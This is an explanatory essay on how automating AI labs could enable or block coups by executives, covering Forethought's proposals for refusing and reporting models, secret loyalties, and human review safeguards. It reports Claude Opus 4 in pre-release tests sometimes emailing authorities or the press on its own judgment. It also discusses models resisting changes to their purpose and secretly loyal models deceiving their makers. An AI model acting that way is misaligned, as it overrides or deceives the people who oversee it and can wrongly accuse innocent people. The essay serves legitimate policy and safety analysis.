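If staff lose the power to cripple their company, they also lose the power to rescue a chief executive. The largest staff revolt at a frontier lab supported the leader, so automation could make it easier for a board to dismiss one. The outcome would then depend on whose instructions the AI systems accepted. If they took instructions from accounts that the board could close, the board could remove the chief executive within minutes. If they obeyed the chief executive personally, the board might have dismissed the only person able to run the company. In the kind of coordination game Singh describes, people hesitate and watch one another before choosing a side,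 which gives a board time to win them over. It would not have that time with AI systems trained to obey one person.

### AI systems that refuse or report

Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse improper orders. Forethought recommends that models follow the law and never help anyone get around a lab's security or insert a secret loyalty. It also suggests that, within companies, AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. That rule could cover a chief executive who breaks the charter without breaking any law, a case where whistleblower statutes often don't protect employees.

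Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It gives much the same reason as Forethought, which is that people who attempt this have always needed many others to cooperate. But the constitution doesn't cover all of Anthropic's specialised models, only its mainstream ones, and the company can rewrite it.

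A model's refusal is also less robust than that of a large staff. Among 1,000 engineers, a few will probably object to an improper request even if most comply, but 1,000 copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same choice. A leader can also keep rewording a request to a model in new conversations, whereas an employee would remember the earlier requests and might tell someone. If the model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts.

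For this reason, Forethought wants labs to log how their staff use AI and review the records. It also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which a model alerts several independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Reporting a request could matter more than refusing it, because a plotter who was refused but not reported could look for other models that would help. Davidson argues that a plotter might succeed with 10% of a military's AI systems if the other 90% responded to a crisis by doing nothing.

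Some models have already behaved this way. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, the model sometimes responded to apparent fraud in invented scenarios by emailing the authorities or the press, if it had the tools to do so and had been told to act boldly. Anthropic didn't present this as a feature, because a model with partial information can accuse innocent people. The problem would be worse in AI research. Scientists who study secret loyalties have to create some for practice, and Forethought concedes that a model would struggle to tell their work from a real plot. It suggests either letting such work go ahead and then checking the logs against each person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve the work first.

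Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, objected that AI systems that always obey the law could make a country too stable, since the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Similarly, if a lab's AI workforce always backed the board, employees could no longer resist directors who wanted to do something reckless. Critics of Forethought's proposals also worry that if models resist attempts to change their purpose, developers might be unable to correct them when that purpose turns out to be wrong.

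Filan suggested that executives who created a secretly loyal model should ask whether it was deceiving them too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests out of the model's training. But he accepted that executives who feared being deceived would hesitate to give their models power quickly. The obvious way to reduce that fear is to have skilled people watch the models closely, and most of those people would presumably oppose the plot. A leader who wants to do without human consent may therefore also have to do without human supervision of the AI, which is a serious risk even for someone with no scruples.

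### Safeguards that keep people involved

Several of Forethought's proposals would deliberately preserve the need for human cooperation. Different teams of people would control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all of it. More than one person would review every piece of code, and projects using a lot of computing power would need more approvals. Employees from several teams would have access to the best AI for research, so that no small group could hide something the others couldn't find. A significant number of employees would also know what the newest models could do and how the company was using them. Whistleblower protection would be a last resort if these arrangements failed.

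Such safeguards work only if people have time to use them. A reviewer who must approve 480 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and will have to trust either the AI that wrote them or another AI that checked them. The lab could then truthfully say that a person had approved every change, even though nobody had understood most of them.

Forethought admits that a leader who wanted power could also abolish the safeguards. It argues that removing a safeguard becomes harder once it is well established and barely reduces productivity, because the leader would need an excuse. It also expects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. This is persuasive about a chief executive who gradually becomes tempted, but much less so about one who has been planning for years and can blame competition for every relaxation of the rules.

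Some critics fear that warning about AI-enabled coups could backfire, because leaders who believe a rival might stage one may put their own allies in charge of the labs or race to seize power first. The best answer so far is that nearly everyone is safer if nobody can win such a contest, since very few people could win it and allies often fall out. Others point out that hackers could impersonate an authorised insider, so even a trustworthy inner circle would not be enough.

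Outside observers can partly make up for a shrinking staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocol covers discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes. This is an improvement for staff, who will have someone independent to talk to on the premises. But six weeks earlier OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Employees may therefore want to see how OpenAI treats the first person who tells the assessors something unwelcome.

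Davidson urges employees of AI labs to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on positive confirmation that nobody is training models to serve particular people. He is wary of employees secretly altering a model to prevent a coup, because that is much like planting a secret loyalty. Open demands are safer, and they work best while the company still needs its staff. If employees wait for proof of a plot, they may get it only after AI has taken over the work they could have refused to do.

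Timing should also matter to would-be collaborators. Forethought notes that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the closest human allies. If an engineer helps a chief executive escape the board in return for a promise of money or influence, the executive will soon have no need to keep it.
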